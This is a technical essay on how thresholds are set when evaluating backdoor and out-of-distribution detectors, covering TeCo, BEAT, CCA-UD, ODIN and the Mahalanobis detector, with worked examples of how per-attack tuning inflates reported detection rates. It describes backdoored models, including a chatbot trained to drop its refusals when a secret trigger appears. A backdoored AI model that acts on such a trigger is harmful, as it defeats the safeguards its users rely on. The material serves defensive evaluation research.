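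The threshold set from clean images needs no knowledge of the attack, and on average it did better than the static threshold. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 96.2%, against 81.0% for the static threshold. But for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it reached only 80.8%, against 89.4%.

Fixing the threshold at 1 supports the paper's claim that TeCo can run without clean data, but accuracy is 10 or 11 points lower than with 50 clean images. The loss is largest for the convolutional network on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy is 65.0%. TeCo's scores separate clean from triggered images well there, as the 96.2% shows, but 1 is a poor threshold for those scores. A threshold of 0.5 would have given 79.3%, although 1 worked much better than 0.5 on the traffic signs.

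These accuracies don't measure how TeCo would perform at a chosen FPR. A threshold set at the mean score, rather than at a quantile, doesn't target any particular share of false alarms. Accuracy also weights false alarms and missed attacks equally, and it depends on the even mix of clean and triggered images. The comparison does show that a threshold can change with the attack and still be one that a defender could set.

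### Recalibrating on the suspect model

The best defence of using a new threshold for each backdoor attack is that an operator could set a threshold in the same way. In a benchmark, seven attacks produce seven models, but an operator usually has one suspect model. The operator can run clean inputs through that model, set the threshold at the appropriate quantile of their scores and use it from then on. Those scores already include any effect the attack had on them. If the researchers set their seven thresholds this way, each reported detection rate is one that an operator could have obtained.

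Yi and colleagues' chatbot detector, BEAT, is well suited to this. It is meant for companies that rent a language model over the internet and can only send it text and read the replies. The attacker has trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a secret trigger. Yi and colleagues assume that the company knows neither the trigger nor how the attacker planted it.

BEAT relies on a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database. It works as follows:

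1. Send the probe alone ten times and keep the first ten words of each reply.
2. Join the user's input to the probe, send the result ten times and again keep the first ten words.
3. Convert all the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of replies, and flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

An ordinary input barely changes the refusals, so the distance is small, whereas an input with the trigger switches them off and changes the replies a great deal. The company can save the replies to the probe alone and reuse them for every input.

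Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on fourteen backdoored models, nine of them made by combining three chatbots with three triggers. With the threshold set separately for each model to give an FPR of 5%, BEAT caught every triggered prompt in every test. A company could find such a threshold without seeing a triggered prompt, by running 100 ordinary prompts through the four steps. With so few prompts, the FPR on new ones could easily be two percentage points above or below 5%. That would barely change the detection rate if triggered prompts' distances are as far from those of ordinary prompts as these results suggest. An unusual trigger can narrow that gap. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word or phrase, BEAT's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to 0.937, though using three probes raised it to 0.965.

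Clean data can also be enough to set a threshold for inspecting a training set. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) proposes CCA-UD, a method for a defender who has already trained a model on suspect data. It groups the images of each class by the features the model computes from them, and finds how each group's average features differ from those of trusted images in the same class. It then adds this difference to the features of trusted images from other classes. If the model assigns most of these altered images to the class under inspection, the group probably carries a trigger.

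Guo and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of trusted images. On handwritten digits with a nine-pixel patch as the trigger, CCA-UD caught 98.3% of the poison and flagged 5.1% of the harmless images in the poisoned class, averaged over many amounts of poison. On traffic signs, the false positive rate for classes without poison rose to about 8%. On photographs of faces, they reused a threshold set for one trigger when three different triggers were present, because the threshold came from harmless data. CCA-UD caught 99.7% of the poison with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

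Recalibration therefore works for some detectors, but the operator has to repeat it whenever the model changes. It also requires clean inputs the operator can trust and a detector whose other settings do not depend on the attack.

### When there is no trusted clean data

Pal and colleagues argue that trusted data can be hard or impossible to get. Their example is a system that predicts autism from home videos, which researchers ask parents to upload. An attacker could upload poisoned videos just as easily. To be sure a video was clean, the researchers would have to supervise the filming, but parents might refuse, and supervision might change how the child behaves. They also cite a survey in which a company that rented machine learning from a provider said it expected the provider to handle robustness.

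One proposed detector has a built-in threshold. It refines SPC by looking for the part of the image where the trigger has its effect and removing the rest before brightening. Each of the 11 brightened copies counts as +1 if the model's answer stays the same and −1 if it changes, and the score is the average. A positive score means that the answer stayed the same for most copies, so the threshold is 0 for every model and every attack.

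On CIFAR-10, this threshold caught 87.9% to 100% of the poison from seven attacks, with FPRs of 10.2% to 15.6%. On two larger image collections, the FPR was 0.3% to 0.6%. A defender with no clean data does not have to choose a threshold but cannot control the FPR, which varied by a factor of about 50 across these tests.

That can be a disadvantage even when the FPR is low. With the Blended attack on ImageNet200, the detector found 93.5% of the poison at an FPR of 0.3%. When Pal and colleagues removed everything it flagged and trained a new model, the backdoor still worked 89.3% of the time. A defender in that position would accept more false alarms to remove more poison, but without clean data could not work out how many a lower threshold would cause.

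### When the calibration set contains attacks

Without trusted data, calibrating on other data, such as recent user inputs or the suspect training set itself, can set the threshold too high. If some of those inputs are attacks with high scores, they are counted as false positives, and the threshold rises to keep the measured rate at its target.

Suppose that an operator calibrates on 1,000 images to get an FPR of 5%, so that 50 of them score above the threshold. Unknown to the operator, 40 of the 1,000 carry the trigger and have the highest scores. Only ten of the 960 clean images then score above the threshold, and the realised FPR is about 1%. In general, if a share c of the calibration set consists of attacks that outscore every harmless input, and c is smaller than the target α:

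realised FPR = (α − c) ÷ (1 − c)

The stricter threshold lowers the FPR but may also miss attacks. The problem is clear once c exceeds α. Most of the training sets that Pal and colleagues tested were 10% poison. If a defender calibrated on such a set for an FPR of 5%, a detector with an AUROC of 1, which ranks every poisoned image above every clean one, would flag no clean images but would leave half of the poisoned ones in the training data.

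The operator could correct for the contamination by adding the share of poison to the target, but would need to know that share.

### Settings that depend on the amount of poison

Some detectors need an estimate of the amount of poison in advance. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE give every training image an outlier score based on its features. As Pal and colleagues describe them, the defender supplies an upper limit ε on the number of poisoned images, and the method flags the 1.5 × ε images with the highest scores. Meta-SIFT is designed to pick out clean images, and needs the share of poisoned images to find all the poisoned ones.

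A limit of this kind largely determines the FPR. Let N be the number of training images and p the number that are actually poisoned. If p is smaller than 1.5 × ε, then even a perfect ranking gives

lowest possible FPR = (1.5 × ε − p) ÷ (N − p)

With 50,000 images and a limit of 5,000, the method always flags 7,500, so its FPR is at least 5.6% if 5,000 images are poisoned and at least 14.1% if only 500 are. Setting the limit too low is worse for security. With a limit of 500 and 5,000 poisoned images, the method flags 750 and so misses at least 85% of the poisoned images.

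To give these methods equal FPRs against attacks that use different amounts of poison, a researcher has to change ε for each attack. A benchmark that supplies the true amount each time tunes the detector to the attack, even without an explicit threshold. Clean data doesn't solve this problem, because it contains no information about how much poison is in the rest of the data.

The dependence is less obvious in other methods. Activation Clustering, one of the competing methods that Guo and colleagues tested, splits the images of each class into two groups by their features. A clean class tends to split into groups of similar size. In a poisoned class, the smaller group should be the poison, so the method flags that group if its share of the class falls below a threshold. The score therefore roughly measures the amount of poison.

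Guo and colleagues also set this threshold on trusted images, aiming for an FPR of 5%. On the digits with the nine-pixel trigger, the method caught 99.3% of the poison when poison made up 25.8% of the class, but none when it made up 35.9%. The smaller group was then too large to fall below the threshold, so the method passed the whole class as clean. Yet the AUROC at 35.9% was 0.998, so a higher threshold would have separated poison from clean images almost perfectly. To choose that threshold, a defender would need to know roughly how much poison to expect, because raising the threshold also makes the method more likely to flag groups in clean classes.

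Cluster Impurity, another rival, blurs the images in each group and checks whether the model's answers change. On the same digits and trigger, with 35.9% poison, the threshold meant to give an FPR of 5% produced an actual FPR of 0.5% and a detection rate of 57.1%, although the AUROC was 0.964. Guo and colleagues found no single threshold that worked for either method across the amounts of poison they tried. They note that the original papers used different thresholds in different cases, which avoided the problem. For most of their remaining experiments, they report only AUROC for these two methods.

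They say that a single threshold did work for CCA-UD and two other methods, SCAn and Beatrix, with average FPRs near 5%. Their detailed results are less favourable to SCAn. On the digits with the nine-pixel trigger, SCAn flagged none of the harmless images in the poisoned class at six of the eight amounts of poison listed, and all of them when poison made up 55% of the class. Like Activation Clustering, SCAn takes the smaller group to be the poison, and at 55% the smaller group is the harmless images. Its AUROC there was 0.001, so no choice of threshold could have helped. CCA-UD, which does not assume that poison is in the minority, caught all the poison at that amount with an FPR of 5%.

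## Thresholds and settings tuned on the attack being tested

TeCo's threshold had to change from one backdoored model to the next because each attack had shifted the scores of clean images. Researchers also change thresholds between attacks that don't affect the scores of harmless inputs. In those cases, the threshold changes only because they chose it by looking at the attack, which an operator can't do in advance.

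### How attack data enter an evaluation

Attack data can affect a result through the threshold, the summary statistic or the settings that produce the scores. Suppose a detector offers four thresholds, and a researcher tests it on ten harmless inputs, ten inputs from attack A and ten inputs from attack B.

| Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | Attack A caught | Attack B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
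| 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 100% | 100% |

Some papers report the accuracy or the F1 score at whichever threshold makes it highest, where

F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false alarms)

A threshold of 0.9 gives the best accuracy and F1 on attack A, with no mistakes. On attack B, a threshold of 0.3 is best on both measures, with an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.83. The researcher can truthfully report that the detector catches 100% of both attacks, but its FPR on the same ten harmless inputs is 0% at the first threshold and 40% at the second. An operator who tolerates no false alarms has to use 0.9 and will miss 80% of attack B.

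An EER also uses a threshold set on the attack being tested, even if the paper never mentions choosing one. The detector's EER is 0% for attack A, at a threshold of 0.9, and 30% for attack B, at a threshold of 0.5.

Readers may not be able to tell from a statistic's name whether its threshold was tuned on the attack. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that "detection accuracy" has two meanings in research on out-of-distribution detection. Some papers use it for the best accuracy at any threshold, and finding that threshold requires labelled outliers (inputs unlike the training data). Others use it for accuracy at the threshold that passes 95% of ordinary inputs, which an operator could find without any outliers.

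Tuning the settings that change the scores is harder to notice than tuning the threshold. A researcher might adjust these settings until the detector separates one attack well from harmless data, then set the threshold on harmless data alone. The FPR is then correct and the threshold looks deployable, but the detection rate still depends on having seen the attack. Reporting the AUROC doesn't avoid this, because it is computed from the tuned scores.

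### Separate and pooled equal error rates

A benchmark with several attacks can compute an EER for each and average them. In the example, the average is 15%, but this assumes that the detector's threshold can be set to 0.9 before attack A and 0.5 before attack B.

The alternative is to pool the attacks and compute one EER. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags 20% of the harmless inputs and misses four of the 20 attacks, all from B, so the pooled EER is 20%. The threshold is still an oracle one, but it is the same for all the attacks.

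The organisers of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for detectors of fake speech, have used both methods. In 2015 they computed an EER for each attack and ranked entries by the average. In 2017, when the challenge turned to recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, they pooled the scores and computed one EER.

Pooling doesn't always give the higher figure. Suppose that at one threshold a detector flags 10% of harmless inputs, misses none of attack A and misses 20% of attack B. With equal numbers of each attack, the pooled EER is 10%. The separate EERs could be 10% for A and 20% for B. This would happen if, at a stricter threshold, the detector missed more of A without raising fewer false alarms and, at a looser one, it raised more false alarms without catching more of B.

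The pooled figure also depends on the mix of attacks. If the test set in the table had 30 inputs from attack A instead of ten, with the same detection rates, the pooled EER would fall from 20% to about 15%, although the detector would be no better. Many inputs from an easy attack can therefore hide a hard one. Separate EERs reveal the hard attack, so they are worth publishing alongside the pooled figure. Some evaluators score a detector by its result on the attack it detects worst.

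### ODIN and its tuning sets

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection have argued about this kind of tuning for years. Most of their detectors aren't meant to catch attackers, but the problem is the same, because nobody knows what the outliers will look like. In a typical test, researchers train an image classifier on one collection, treat new images from that collection as harmless, and use several other collections as outliers.

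Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector called ODIN. Earlier work had flagged an image if the classifier's highest class probability was low. ODIN adds two steps before making that check:

1. Change every pixel by a small amount ε, in the direction that raises the highest probability.
2. Divide the classifier's outputs f by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

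probability of class i = exp(f_i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(f_j ÷ T) over all classes j

The pixel change tends to raise the probability more for familiar images than for outliers. A high temperature makes the score depend mainly on how far the largest output exceeds the average of the others, and that gap is usually wider for familiar images.

Liang and colleagues treat familiar images as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of outliers that ODIN misses. They report it at a true positive rate of 95%, meaning that ODIN accepts 95% of familiar images. If outliers are the positive class instead, the same figure is the miss rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

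ODIN's developers set aside 1,000 images from each outlier collection to choose the temperature T and the size of the pixel change ε. They tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes, and kept the pair that missed the fewest of those images at an FPR of 5%. Then they tested ODIN on the rest of the same collection. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the miss rate for cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet fell from 34.7% with the earlier method to 4.3% with ODIN.

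The threshold for an FPR of 5% is set using only familiar images, so the comparison with the earlier method is properly matched. T and ε, however, are tuned using outliers. Tuning on images held out from the test set keeps T and ε from fitting individual test images, but they can still fit the type of outlier being tested.

Liang and colleagues tuned on each of seven collections of outliers, tested on all seven, and concluded that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". The table gives the miss rates for four of these collections at an FPR of 5%. LSUN and iSUN are collections of photographed scenes.

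| Outliers tested | Earlier method | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |

Six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results, which supports the claim. The exception was cropped LSUN, whose best setting was no pixel change. Using that setting doubled the miss rate for iSUN and nearly doubled it for resized Tiny ImageNet. Every ODIN figure is still far below the earlier method's, so the choice of tuning outliers affects ODIN's miss rate but not whether it beats the earlier method.

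The choice mattered more with a Wide ResNet classifier. ODIN missed 21.8% of cropped LSUN images when tuned on that collection and 28% to 31% when tuned on any other.

Images set aside for tuning can also share an accidental feature with the test images. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, found that the cropped images published with ODIN had a black frame two pixels wide. In one test on cropped Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's AUROC was 0.945 with the frame and 0.885 without it. If framed images are split into tuning and test sets, both sets contain the frame, so the test results can't reveal the problem.

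### Testing on outliers left out of the tuning

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test in which the tuning outliers and the test outliers always come from different collections. It works as follows:

1. Train the detector's underlying model on a source collection, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate new source images from one outlier collection.
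3. Measure accuracy on further source images and a different outlier collection.
4. Repeat for every compatible combination of collections and average the results.

Both classes count equally, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on 308 combinations of three collections. For comparison, they ran the conventional test on all 46 possible pairs, using the same outlier collection for tuning and testing.

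An ordinary classifier trained to tell the source images from the tuning outliers had the largest drop. It was nearly perfect in the conventional test but averaged 68% on outliers from a new collection. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the tuning outliers, the more the conventional test overestimated its performance.

ODIN had less freedom and did better, leading on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%. On small, simple images such as handwritten digits, measuring the distance to the nearest training images worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for use on realistic images.

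That conclusion may be too pessimistic for an operator who tunes carefully. The averages include every available tuning set, even random noise, while Shafaei and colleagues advise operators to tune on as wide a variety of outliers as possible. Low accuracy can also result from either a badly placed threshold or scores that fail to separate the new outliers from normal data, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. The test also doesn't hold the FPR constant, so two methods with equal accuracy may raise very different numbers of false alarms.

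### The Mahalanobis detector

Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the test using AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold, so any loss from tuning on the wrong outliers must come from the scores.

They tested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which was then among the best in conventional tests. The Mahalanobis detector records the classifier's internal activity on training images and finds the centre and spread of that activity for each class. It then measures how far a new image's activity lies from the nearest centre, relative to the spread. It does this at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the distances. Its developers fitted two settings to sample outliers: the weights and the size of an ODIN-style pixel change.

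The table gives AUROCs for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The "other outliers" columns show averages over many tuning sets. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos.

| Outliers tested | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on other outliers | ODIN, tuned on the same outliers | ODIN, tuned on other outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.968 | 0.753 | 0.881 | 0.861 |
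| iSUN | 0.970 | 0.752 | 0.883 | 0.863 |
| SVHN | 0.965 | 0.689 | 0.916 | 0.802 |

The Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN in every row when both are tuned on the outliers used for testing, but ODIN does better in every row when neither is. The rows for "other outliers" are almost certainly labeled with the test set, because two methods that needed no tuning have the same figures there as in their separate results on the named datasets. According to the paper's appendix, the labels give the tuning set.

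Results varied widely around these averages. On resized Tiny ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.26 across tuning sets and training runs. When Techapanurak and colleagues tuned it on the same outliers used for testing, the standard deviation across five training runs was 0.003, so nearly all the variation came from the choice of tuning set. Tuning worked best with outliers similar to the test outliers. With a Wide ResNet, other photographs were among the best tuning sets for Tiny ImageNet, while pictures of digits or letters were best for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes.

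Not every classifier had this problem. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on other outliers lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC only from 0.992 to 0.970 on resized Tiny ImageNet, and from 0.993 to 0.986 on SVHN. An operator who tested only that classifier would have had no warning that others could have the problem.

Techapanurak and colleagues proposed a detector with no such settings. It compares the direction of an image's features with the direction the classifier has learned for each class, and flags the image if no class is close. In the CIFAR-100 test, its AUROC on resized Tiny ImageNet was 0.978, higher than that of the Mahalanobis detector even when the latter was ideally tuned.

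Outliers can also influence the design of a detector that has no settings. Techapanurak and colleagues compared several versions of their detector on resized Tiny ImageNet, which was also one of their test sets. Changing how they trained the last layer raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.958 with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Their detector also did well on many other datasets, so this overlap is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

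### Tuning without outliers

By 2026, OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, was supplying a standard set of tuning outliers for each source collection. In February that year, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, showed that replacing one tuning set with another could change the ranking of leading detectors. They also proposed a way to tune with only the classifier's training data:

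1. Remove some classes at random from the training data and train a new classifier on the rest.
2. Treat images from the removed classes as outliers.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the detector settings that work best on average.
4. Use those settings with the original classifier, which was trained on every class.

For CIFAR-10, they removed one to five of the ten classes, making ten random choices for each number, and so trained 50 classifiers. They compared the method with two substitutes for real outliers that are easier to obtain: images of random noise and training images with small adversarial changes.

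Detectors with more settings generally gained more. VRA, which has three settings, reshapes the classifier's internal activity before scoring an image. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, its AUROC was 0.718 after tuning on noise, 0.857 after tuning on adversarial images and 0.862 after tuning on removed classes. KNN has one setting, the number of nearest training images to consult, and its AUROC was 0.896 with all three tuning sets.

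Even when a detector has only one setting, the data used to tune it can substantially change its measured performance. For a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, KNN's AUROC on photographs of plants and animals was 0.638 after tuning on noise and 0.860 after tuning on removed classes.

Mondal and colleagues describe their method as generally comparable to tuning on the outliers that OpenOOD supplies. But on the two ImageNet collections, removing classes gave a higher AUROC for four of the five detectors when the outliers were similar to the training data, and a lower AUROC for all five when the outliers were very different. The largest drop was for PLF, a detector with seven settings, whose AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.919 on ImageNet-1K.

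This pattern makes sense because a removed class of animals or vehicles resembles the classes that remain. The supplied outliers also had an advantage because they came from OpenImage-O, one of the very different collections in the test. Some of the loss may therefore result from giving up data that an operator wouldn't have had.

### One detector at three thresholds

Even with the scores fixed, the choice of threshold can change a result greatly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took two detectors with CIFAR-10 classifiers and kept their settings the same throughout. One was ODIN. The other was SNGP, which replaces the classifier's last layer with one that estimates uncertainty. They set the threshold in three ways:

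- separately for each outlier collection, at its EER
- once, at an FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10 images
- once, at the EER for CIFAR-100, a collection they kept out of the final test

| Detector and outliers | Both error rates at the collection's own EER threshold | Miss rate at 5% FPR | FPR and miss rate at the CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 4.7% | 4.3% | 19.6% and 0.5% |
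| ODIN, SVHN | 18.5% | 50.9% | 19.6% and 17.0% |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 8.4% | 14.1% | 16.2% and 3.2% |
| SNGP, SVHN | 5.0% | 5.0% | 16.2% and 0.8% |

ODIN's EER of 18.5% on SVHN and its miss rate of 50.9% come from two points on the same ROC curve. At the EER threshold, ODIN catches 81.5% of the house numbers and flags 18.5% of ordinary images. At the stricter threshold, it catches 49.1% and flags 5%. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the EERs might expect one system to have error rates of 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5% on SVHN.

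No single threshold can do that. The EER threshold for Tiny ImageNet flags 4.7% of ordinary images, slightly fewer than the 5% threshold, so it must miss at least 50.9% of SVHN. The EER threshold for SVHN would catch nearly all of Tiny ImageNet but raise four times as many false alarms.

An operator could set the threshold with outliers from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 images look much like the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the threshold that makes the two error rates equal has a high FPR. It happens to suit SVHN, but it flags almost a fifth of ordinary images. An operator who can tolerate only a 5% FPR would have to set the threshold on ordinary images instead, and ODIN would then miss half of the SVHN house numbers.

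### What an oracle threshold can measure

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call the separate EER thresholds "unrealistic in practice", but include them as a reference for ideal performance. Like other EER results, results at these thresholds show how well the scores separate the inputs, regardless of where an operator would set the threshold. A researcher developing a new score needs to know this to tell whether poor results call for a better detector or only a better threshold.

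Oracle results can also rule detectors out. If the best accuracy at any threshold is 60% on a test set, no threshold fixed in advance can do better on that set with the same scores. A high figure is less informative, because an operator would still need a way to find the threshold that produced it.

This upper bound applies only to the quantity that the researcher optimised. An EER isn't an upper bound on the detection rate, or even on accuracy. On SVHN, ODIN misses 17.0% of outliers at the CIFAR-100 threshold and 18.5% at its own EER threshold. The CIFAR-100 threshold also gives a slightly lower average error, 18.3%, which is possible because the average error isn't always smallest where the two errors are equal.

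Tuning detectors' settings on the attack being tested weakens the case that oracle results are a fair comparison. Even when every detector has the same access to the attack, detectors with more settings can make more use of that access. The Mahalanobis detector's lead over ODIN depended on that access. An oracle threshold adjusts one number for each detector, while fitting the score settings changes the scores being compared.

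An oracle result also doesn't reveal how precisely an operator would have to place the threshold. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 1 when one leaves a wide gap between harmless and outlier scores and the other leaves almost none. To measure this, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1:

AUTC = (average FPR over all thresholds + average miss rate over all thresholds) ÷ 2

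A detector can miss more outliers at a fixed FPR than one with a higher AUTC, although a lower AUTC is supposed to mean that the threshold is easier to set. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had an AUTC of 0.264 and ODIN had 0.336, but with the threshold at an FPR of 5%, SNGP missed 14.1% of the outliers and ODIN missed 4.3%. The AUTC also changes if a developer stretches or compresses the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge, even though an operator who adjusted the threshold to match would flag the same images.

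## How per-attack tuning changes reported detection rates

Picking the best threshold for each attack can only raise the average reported result. Using the same FPR for every attack usually raises the average detection rate too, but sometimes lowers it.

### Choosing the best threshold for each attack

Let M_a(θ) be a detector's result on attack a at threshold θ, such as its accuracy or F1. Whatever threshold an operator freezes, the best result on attack a at any threshold is at least M_a(θ). Averaging over the attacks gives

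average of the best results for each attack ≥ average of M_a(θ) over all attacks

This is true for every θ, including the one with the best average, so no frozen threshold can beat per-attack tuning on the measure the researcher tuned. The two are equal only if one threshold is best for every attack.

The previous section's example had ten harmless inputs and ten inputs from each of two attacks, A and B. These are the accuracies at its four thresholds:

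| Threshold | Accuracy on attack A | Accuracy on attack B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best for each attack | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Tuning the threshold separately for each attack gives an average detection rate of 90%, while no single threshold averages more than 80% across the two attacks. The harmless scores are the same for both attacks, so the extra ten percentage points come entirely from using the attacks to choose the thresholds.

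The symbol θ can also stand for a detector's other settings. An extra setting gives the researcher more combinations to choose from, so it can raise the tuned average but never lower it.

### Equal false positive rates with identical ROC curves

Some backdoored models change the scores a detector gives to harmless inputs. When attacks do this, each one gets its own threshold, even if researchers set the threshold using only harmless inputs.

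Suppose a detector screens inputs for two backdoored models. For model A, harmless inputs score 0 on average and attacks score 2. For model B, the averages are 1 and 3. Scores in all four groups are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The two ROC curves are identical because adding one point to every score doesn't change the order of the scores.

| Threshold | FPR, model A | Detection, model A | FPR, model B | Detection, model B | Mean FPR | Mean detection |
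|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 for A, 2.645 for B | 5.0% | 63.9% | 5.0% | 63.9% | 5.0% | 63.9% |
| 2.34 for both | 1.0% | 36.7% | 9.0% | 74.5% | 5.0% | 55.6% |
| 1.645 for both | 5.0% | 63.9% | 26.0% | 91.2% | 15.5% | 77.6% |
| 2.645 for both | 0.4% | 26.0% | 5.0% | 63.9% | 2.7% | 44.9% |

A paper that matched the FPRs would report a detection rate of 63.9% for both attacks. An operator who needs one threshold for both models, and can tolerate the same total number of false alarms, has to set it at 2.34. At that threshold the detector catches 55.6% of attacks on average, so the matched figure is 8.3 points too high for this operator.

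The loss comes from the shape of the ROC curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Under model A, the frozen threshold lowers the FPR by four points and the detection rate by 27 points. Under model B, it raises the FPR by four points but the detection rate by only about 11 points.

Mathematicians call a curve of this shape concave. Let R(t) be the detection rate at an FPR of t, and let t_a be the FPR that the frozen threshold produces for attack a. If R is concave and the same for every attack, Jensen's inequality gives

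average of R(t_a) ≤ R(average of t_a)

The left side is the frozen threshold's average detection rate, and the right side is the detection rate reported in a matched comparison at the same mean FPR.

Doctors have the same choice when a test's scores vary with age. They can use one cutoff for everyone, or a separate cutoff for each age group so that every group has the same FPR. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) compares the two using Jensen's inequality. If the groups have identical concave ROC curves, and ill and healthy people have the same mix of ages, separate cutoffs detect at least as many ill people as the single cutoff.

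Freezing a threshold can also lead to more false alarms instead of more missed attacks. An operator who sets the threshold at an FPR of 5% on model A and keeps it for model B will catch 91.2% of B's attacks, far more than the matched figure, but will also flag 26% of harmless inputs. If a paper gave only the detection rates, freezing the threshold would seem to have improved the detector. An operator who set the threshold on model B and kept it for model A would have very few false alarms but would catch only 26% of the attacks.

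Jensen's inequality also depends on the curve being concave. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* that ROC curves should be concave, at least when used to judge how much information the scores contain. A dent in the curve means that some higher scores are weaker evidence of an event than lower ones, and a forecaster can remove it by choosing at random between two thresholds.

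However, few operators randomise, and a curve with a dent can reverse the bias. Suppose both models have the curve from the first section's example, where every attack outscores 94% of harmless inputs. Matching at an FPR of 5% catches no attacks. A frozen threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on one model and 9% on the other catches no attacks on the first and every attack on the second, or 50% on average. MTK's curve is nearly this steep for the attacks of which it caught only 11.4%, because its detection rate on them reaches 100% when the FPR rises by at most two percentage points.

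### Different curves can reverse the bias

Matching can also understate the average detection rate when both curves are concave but one attack is easier to detect than the other. Suppose that under model A, harmless inputs score 0 on average and attacks score 4, while under model B, harmless inputs score 0.5 on average and attacks score 1.5. All variances are again 1.

| Threshold | FPR, model A | Detection, model A | FPR, model B | Detection, model B | Mean FPR | Mean detection |
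|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 for A, 2.145 for B | 5.0% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 26.0% | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| 1.946 for both | 2.6% | 98.0% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 5.0% | 65.4% |

With the same number of false alarms, the single threshold's detection rate is 2.9 points higher because it happens to shift false alarms from model A to model B. Raising the FPR from 5% to 6% would add about 3 points of detection on B but only about 0.2 on A, where the attack is already easy to detect.

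That was luck, because if A's scores were half a point higher and B's half a point lower, the matched results would be the same, but a threshold of 1.946 would detect only 58.3% on average. The bias therefore depends on whether the attacks that are hard to detect also raise the harmless scores. Researchers can't find its direction from the matched results alone.

Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez state in an appendix that separate cutoffs are never worse, even when the concave curves differ between groups. The example above meets their conditions but contradicts this claim. In their proof, they average each group's curve over the FPRs of every group, but then treat the result as if they had evaluated each curve only at its own group's FPR. The two averages are equal when the curves are identical, so the claim still holds in that case.

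### Unequal mixes of attacks and harmless inputs

In the comparisons so far, each model accounts for the same share of the harmless inputs as of the attacks. In a test set that pools several sources, those shares may differ, and the pooled result can then be higher than the matched one even if the curves are identical.

Suppose that harmless inputs and attacks have average scores of 0 and 2 for model A and 1 and 3 for model B, as before, and that 80% of the harmless inputs went to A and 80% of the attacks went to B. A single threshold of 2.0 flags 5% of all harmless inputs and catches 77.3% of all attacks, compared with 63.9% for the matched thresholds. The detection rate is higher because B produces higher scores and most of its inputs are attacks, so telling the two models apart helps the detector separate attacks from harmless inputs. An operator would see the same benefit only if real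 attacks were concentrated in the same way.

Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez found a large effect of this kind when they tested how well body mass index identifies people with several risk factors for heart disease. The AUROC fell from 0.766 for the pooled data to 0.667 after they adjusted for age and gender, because the pooled figure included some of the predictive power of age and gender.

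### Setting the threshold on the test data

Researchers often set a matched threshold on the same harmless inputs they test on, which biases the result slightly in the detector's favour.

Suppose a test set has 200 harmless inputs and the target false positive rate (FPR) is 5%, so the detector may flag at most ten of them. A researcher who wants the highest detection rate sets the threshold as low as the target allows, at the 11th highest harmless score. The 200 scores divide the range of possible scores into 201 intervals, and a new harmless input from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of them. The detector flags the input if it falls in one of the 11 intervals above the threshold, so the expected FPR on new data is 11/201, or about 5.5%.

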